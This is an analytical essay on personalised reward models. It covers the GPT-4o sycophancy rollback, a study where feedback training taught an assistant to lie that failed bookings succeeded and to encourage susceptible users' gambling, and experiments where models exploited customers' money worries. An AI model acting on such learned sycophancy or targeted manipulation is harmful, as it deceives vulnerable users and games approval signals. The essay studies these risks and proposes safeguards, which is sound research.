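A user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes. Elo can keep these ratings close to their common starting point, but it doesn't use other people's votes to move them toward the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues' suggestion that the Bradley–Terry scores capture individual preferences which Elo smooths toward that ranking therefore doesn't work. If the typical user's preferences really were unrelated to everyone else's, the Elo correlation would also be near zero.

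More likely, the Bradley–Terry scores are unstable with so few votes. If a model wins its only two comparisons, the score that makes those wins most probable is infinite, so its reported score depends on where the software stops. And if a user's votes never connect two sets of models, those votes can't determine how one set ranks against the other.

Sparse data could also produce much of the shortfall in the Elo figure. Suppose all users have identical preferences, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 59 votes spread over 20 models, each model appears about six times, and its observed win rate has a standard error of about 20 points. The expected correlation with the true win rates is

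15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.60

With 25 votes, the standard error is about 32 points and the expected correlation falls to 0.43. The 15 points are a guess, and Elo ratings aren't simple win rates, but a correlation of 0.43 doesn't require large differences in taste.

Users also ask about different things. A programmer and a novelist could agree about every answer and still rank the models differently, because some models are better at code. The researchers predicted a user's Elo ratings from the topics and style of that user's questions with 35% less error than assuming the average ratings. However, they tested this on only 18 users and chose their neural network's design by its error on the same 18, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

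A better test would split each user's votes in half and check whether the personal ranking from one half predicts the other half better than the overall ranking does.

### Giving the reward model a description of the person

A developer can avoid the shortage of votes by telling the reward model what the person wants. The best model on *Personalized RewardBench*, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.9% of the time when the researchers withheld all information about the users, which left it no basis for personalising. When they gave it each user's actual requirements, it chose correctly 97.8% to 99.1% of the time.

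The higher figures are partly circular because the researchers had also used Gemini 3 Flash to write the answers, telling it to meet the requirements in one and avoid them in the other. The high scores therefore mainly show that the model can recognise whether an answer follows a list.

The lower figure doesn't perfectly isolate personal taste either. On average, human raters scored the rejected answers 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5 for helpfulness and the preferred ones 4.9 to 5.0, so a pooled model could get some pairs right just by picking the more helpful answer.

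A real assistant is more likely to have a user's past questions than a list of their requirements. Adding up to ten relevant items from that history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn the history into a list of probable requirements recovered the lost accuracy, and often made predictions more accurate than they were with no history. The history contains useful information, but a reward model trained only on questions and answers can't easily extract it.

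### From better predictions to better answers

Developers use reward models to change what an AI writes, so predicting people's choices is only useful if it leads to better answers. *Personalized RewardBench* tested this with six reward models. It used each one to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a small language model, and another AI judged the results against the users' requirements. The least accurate reward model, which predicted choices correctly about 54% of the time, came second in both tests.

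Accuracy correlated with the quality of the results at 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. The researchers call their benchmark a faithful predictor of results because older benchmarks did worse. But with six models, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant.

Rezk and colleagues examined the link with personal reward models. Training a separate language model for every user would be very expensive, so they used *reward-guided decoding*, in which a personal reward model influences a shared language model's choice of each word. They defined *policy accuracy* as how often the two models' combined score favours the answer the person preferred.

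On the Reddit summaries, Kendall's tau between reward accuracy and policy accuracy was 0.08 to 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. This means the two measures ranked 54% to about 65% of pairs of methods in the same order, where chance would give 50%. These figures are imprecise because there were only eight methods to rank. Still, there is good reason to expect a weak link, because a reward model is trained to compare finished answers, while reward-guided decoding requires scoring half-written ones.

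Policy accuracy still doesn't measure what the AI writes. To test that, Rezk and colleagues had language models write titles for researchers' abstracts and measured their word overlap with the researchers' own titles, out of 100. With the largest language model, the three best reward models all scored about 46, though their accuracies were 66%, 67% and 85%. Two others with 85% accuracy scored only 41 and 39. The language model scored 45.5 with no personalisation and 48.9 when it saw a few relevant examples of the researcher's earlier work, so the examples helped more than any of the reward models.

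High reward accuracy may have meant little in this experiment, because the rejected title in each pair belonged to a different paper. A reward model could do well by checking which title fitted the abstract, without learning the author's style. The best pooled model reached 85% with no information about the author. The experiment therefore gives more reason to avoid relying on reward accuracy than to reject personalisation.

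Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about 47 real users from their past conversations with chatbots, then had five language models answer new questions with and without the relevant facts. Three human annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Even the best models' personalised answers averaged only slightly above neutral.

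Some of the errors occurred before the models wrote a response. The models inferred broad facts from slight evidence, such as that someone was learning French because of one translation request. They also treated 40% to 60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a new question, compared with about 20% for the annotators. One model treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

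Language models also rated the personalised answers more highly than people did. Several scored answers higher when they mentioned the user's interests, which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings. A generative reward model with the same bias could train an assistant to mention users' interests without making its answers any more useful.

Reward models trained on the human ratings correlated with them at only about 0.3. Disagreement among the annotators explains only part of this low figure. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.33, but averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, so a model that perfectly captured what the annotators had in common would correlate with their average at about 0.77. The annotators were also judging on behalf of users they didn't know, who might have liked different answers.

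## Risks of fitting a reward to one person

Even a reward model that predicted every choice a person makes could serve that person badly, because people sometimes approve of answers that do them no good. Someone may give a thumbs-up to reassurance that turns out a month later to be wrong. A simple equation separates approval from benefit:

approval = benefit + shared bias + personal bias

*Benefit* is how much an answer helps the person. *Shared bias* is the average extra approval people give an answer for other reasons, such as enjoying flattery. *Personal bias* is how far one person departs from that average. Pooling averages out the personal biases but keeps the shared one. A perfectly fitted personal model learns both, along with the person's tastes.

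Suppose Carla drinks wine every night to get to sleep and asks whether this matters. She gets two comforting replies, but the first suggests cutting down and the second tells her not to worry. The first reply is better by 2 points for her and for nearly everyone else who might ask. People in general like to hear that they needn't change, which adds 1 point to their approval of the second reply. Carla is also exhausted, which adds another 2 points to hers. The average person therefore prefers the first reply by 1 point, while Carla prefers the second by 1.

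Suppose Carla tends to pick the worse of two replies. A reward model fitted only to her picks ranks the worse reply first, and more of her picks strengthen that error. A model pooled across people ranks the better reply first. If each model separates the replies by one point, partial pooling with a weight of w on Carla's own data gives the better reply a lead of (1 − w) − w, or 1 − 2w. The better reply therefore ranks first only when w is below one half.

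Carla and Greta look the same in the data because both consistently choose an answer that most people rank lower. A developer who wants to serve minority users has to take such choices seriously. To tell whether a choice reflects bias or taste, the developer needs outside evidence, such as how Carla is sleeping a month later or which reply she then wishes she had received. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, accept that people might not endorse the results of personalisation on reflection, particularly when a system infers their preferences instead of asking.

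### The GPT-4o rollback

Pooling doesn't help with a bias that most people share. If the general liking for reassurance had been worth 3 points instead of 1, the pooled model would also have ranked the worse reply first.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

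OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) examines an update that made a model more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes involved memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the problem, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it does not estimate how much they contributed.

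The checks before release had the same weakness, because measuring users' approval can't reveal a fault that they like. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' positive response. The release process had no specific test for sycophancy.

The account describes no separate reward for each user, so this was a failure of pooled feedback. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to add personalisation features that let users control ChatGPT's behaviour. A setting someone chooses is probably safer than a reward inferred from their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, although people can also use a setting to ask for flattery.

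### Learning to target susceptible users

People soon notice when a model flatters everyone, but a model that knows something about its users could flatter only the people it works on. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback can produce this behaviour.

The researchers used a language model to play each user and rate the assistant's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, they treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second. Some simulated users were struggling with a harmful habit, such as gambling. Others wanted to book something through a tool that always failed, were considering a risky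 activity, or asked about politics.

In the first experiments, all the users were *gameable*, meaning that the assistant could win their approval through harmful behaviour. Such behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The assistant told people that failed bookings had succeeded and praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medicines from work to pay for lottery tickets.

The researchers then made only some of the users with harmful habits gameable. The gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, while the other users rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' habits and treat the rest appropriately.

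This assistant was a single model trained on everyone's feedback. It could treat people differently because their profiles were part of its input, so sharing one model doesn't prevent targeting when the input includes enough about each user. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to be worse with a separate model for each user.

An assistant can learn to target gameable users even when their profiles don't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to target people who liked red. In another version, there was no difference at the start, so the assistant had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

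More personal data can increase the risk. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much approval from a gameable user as it loses from anyone else. It raises the average reward only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so the assistant needs evidence that is more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. One short question will rarely provide that, but a long history might. If the reward is fitted to one gameable person, the assistant needs no such evidence, because that person's approval already favours the harmful reply.

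Ordinary tests can easily miss this behaviour. If 2% of users are gameable and all of them receive harmful advice, the overall rate is still only 2%. Williams and colleagues found that an assistant trained with this share of gameable users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some cases, but in the booking task the assistant stopped lying and learned to talk people out of booking instead.

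These users rewarded harm because the researchers told the simulator to make them do so. The experiment shows what training can learn if such users exist, but doesn't measure how common they are. Selecting only the best-rated sixteenth may also give a small group unusual influence. If the gameable 2% gave the highest ratings, they could supply nearly a third of the thumbs-up examples.

### Later evidence on targeting

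Newer models also exploit people's difficulties when given a reason to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, recorded which of two options each of 15 models recommended to a customer, then secretly instructed the model to promote the other one. They wrote the customers' messages in pairs, one disclosing a difficulty, such as being short of money, and the other stating the opposite.

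Fourteen of the models promoted the assigned option, and 12 of them used distress or money worries to do so. For example, a model told to promote a $150 voucher over a $420 refund gave the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher. Across the nine open models, the secret goal increased how often models used the customer's finances as an argument, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger for people short of money than for others. For the newest Gemini model tested, the difference was 21.6 points. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1% of its replies, so developers can apparently train models to resist such instructions.

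The models in this experiment got their goal from a prompt, so the results show that many models already have a skill that training on feedback could reward, but not that such training causes targeting. Jiang and colleagues also measured only what the models wrote, and no real customers made any decisions.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people's compliance depended on how a message was framed, and that appeals to authority and emotion had the strongest effects. Some effects were still present a week later. Someone who usually resists manipulation may also be susceptible when tired or frightened, so a developer who relied on a fixed list of vulnerable users would fail to protect people at many of the moments that matter.

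### Persuasion adapted to bodily signals

Bodily signals could reveal such moments without the person saying anything. *Sensed but Not Told* tested whether using these signals makes a chatbot more persuasive. Twenty-four people each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued each time against an opinion the person held. They wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size.

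In two of the conversations, the chatbot received figures showing how much the person's heart rate and pupil size had varied during each turn, along with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt to it and not mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither. The researchers told participants about the sensing after the second conversation, so each person had one conversation of each kind before learning of it.

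Before participants were told about the sensing, they rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 with sensing and 2.33 without. Over all four conversations, people moved toward the chatbot's position 53% of the time with sensing and 26% of the time without. The average extra shift with sensing was 0.57 points on a seven-point scale, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be very small.

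Once people knew about the sensing, the advantage in persuasiveness ratings fell to 0.33 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers found no clear change in the effect on opinions. Because they always revealed the sensing halfway through, the lower ratings could also be due to the order of the conversations. The study reports no results on trust. In an interview, one participant who knew about the sensing "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

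It's also uncertain whether the signals changed anyone's mind. In a pilot, judges almost always recognised emotional adaptation when the model had the data and the instructions, but only 15% of the time when it had the instructions alone. The data therefore seem to have affected what the chatbot wrote. But the main experiment didn't test the same instructions with somebody else's heart rate. The chatbot asked fewer questions with sensing, and this more assertive style may have persuaded people whether or not it suited their state.

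The chatbot did not learn from the signals during the experiment. If developers rewarded a model for bodily responses that tend to come before agreement, it could learn which arguments produce those responses in each person.

### Personalisation within bounds

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Personalisation within bounds* that the usual alternative to personalisation isn't neutral, because developers already fit models to the preferences of paid annotators, typically fewer than 100. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Fitting models to users instead could represent more people and give them more control, but it could also make them dependent on the model, reinforce their biases and divide society. The researchers therefore propose three tiers of rules, in which a lower tier can't override a higher one.

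| Tier | Who decides | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed restrictions | The law, with the model's provider enforcing it | No terrorist content or threats of violence |
| 2. Organisational rules | The provider of the model or application | Several viewpoints on contested questions |
| 3. Personal requirements | The user | Length, tone and style |

Under these rules, a user could have a sarcastic assistant but not a racist one.

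The difficulty is deciding who sets the bounds. Existing law determines much of the first tier, but companies control the second, and a restriction in a widely used model affects every application built on it. Kirk and colleagues describe this as both an opportunity and a threat, and leave open which principles should decide what belongs in each tier. They also acknowledge that people with enough skill and computing power can adapt an open model themselves, which makes all the rules hard to enforce.

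Shared limits may also bring back majority rule. If a company fits its limits to pooled ratings of harm, those limits will follow the majority's view, and people in the minority can't change them through personal settings. Such ratings can depend heavily on who gives them, as the filtering of annotators in PluriHarms showed.

This objection is strong when a limit enforces a disputed value but much weaker when the limit protects other people from violence. In their 2024 article, Kirk and colleagues mention John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which would allow any personalisation that doesn't harm others and so leave most opinions and habits to the user. But it wouldn't protect Carla or a gambler whom an assistant encourages to keep playing, because most of the harm falls on the users themselves.

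A rule about the assistant's methods could protect users without letting the majority decide how they live. For example, a user who drinks would be free to continue, but the assistant couldn't tell her that drinking was harmless just because she liked hearing it.

### Common safety rules and personal taste

To apply the same safety rules to every user, developers have to keep those rules separate from the personal reward. If they add the two into a single score, a harmful reply that scores 5 points lower than a safe one on safety but 6 points higher on the user's fitted preferences will rank first.

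A safer design works in two steps. First, a shared safety model rejects every reply that falls below a fixed standard, and developers never adjust this model to an individual's approval. The system then ranks the remaining replies by

q(x, y) + t_i(x, y)

where q is a shared quality score and t_i is person i's taste, which must stay between −c and +c. Taste can then reverse the order of two replies only if their quality scores differ by less than 2c. If c is 0.4 and q is the pooled reward, Carla still gets the advice to cut down, because its lead of 1 is more than 0.8. But Greta doesn't get the answer she prefers either, since the pooled gap against it was 1.4. A limit on the size of the taste term can't distinguish between them.

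A more precise approach is to limit what the taste term can learn by fitting it only to pairs of replies that give the same advice in different styles. Carla's picks would then teach the model that she wants comfort, but not that she wants permission to drink. This doesn't fully separate style from advice, because a warm tone can suggest approval. Some legitimate preferences, such as a wish for religious consolation, also concern content, and asking people about these directly would be safer.

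Rules shared by all users can still take personal facts into account. For example, applying the rule "Don't encourage a habit that the user is trying to break" requires knowing which habits each user is trying to break. Those facts should affect how the rule applies, but the user's approval shouldn't loosen it. A separate safety model avoids relying on personal reward models for this judgement, since some became worse at it after further training.

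The booking task showed that filtering alone isn't enough, so developers should also send the same question with different user profiles and check whether any change in the advice is justified. Automatic detectors can help too. Jiang and colleagues trained some on customers' messages and models' replies, and these distinguished exploitative arguments from other sales talk with up to 83% accuracy. They missed more cases when the customer really was vulnerable, so replies to vulnerable people probably also need human review.

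### Privacy and emotion recognition

A personal reward model requires a record of who gave each signal, which a pooled model doesn't need. The fitted model can also reveal things the user has never said. For example, a high weight on religious answers suggests that the user is religious. If the user's preferences are stored as written criteria, an intruder can read them even more easily.

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Kirk and colleagues point out that it's unclear how anyone could enforce this right against a large neural network. A company can easily delete Ana's personal weights, but her picks have also influenced the reward functions she shares with other users. Federated training keeps her comparisons on her device but doesn't remove that influence.

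Bodily data raise further problems because people can't easily control what the data reveal about them. In workplaces and education, the European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions from such data, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere, organisations using these systems have had to notify the people concerned since 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that enforcement of the Act's bans on AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities was due to begin on the same day. Stricter duties for high-risk systems in fields such as biometrics won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

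A reward model that infers satisfaction from heart rate would probably count as emotion recognition. The EU's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace could therefore prevent companies there from fitting such a model to their employees, including paid annotators, who would otherwise be the easiest people to calibrate it to.

Notifying people that a system is sensing them doesn't tell them how the sensing changes its answers. *Sensed but Not Told* recommends a visible sign whenever the system is using bodily data, and a log of the signals and instructions the model received. It also recommends letting users switch off the adaptation without losing the service. The switch would have to remove both the data and the instructions to adapt, because a model that keeps the instructions could still guess the person's state from their words.
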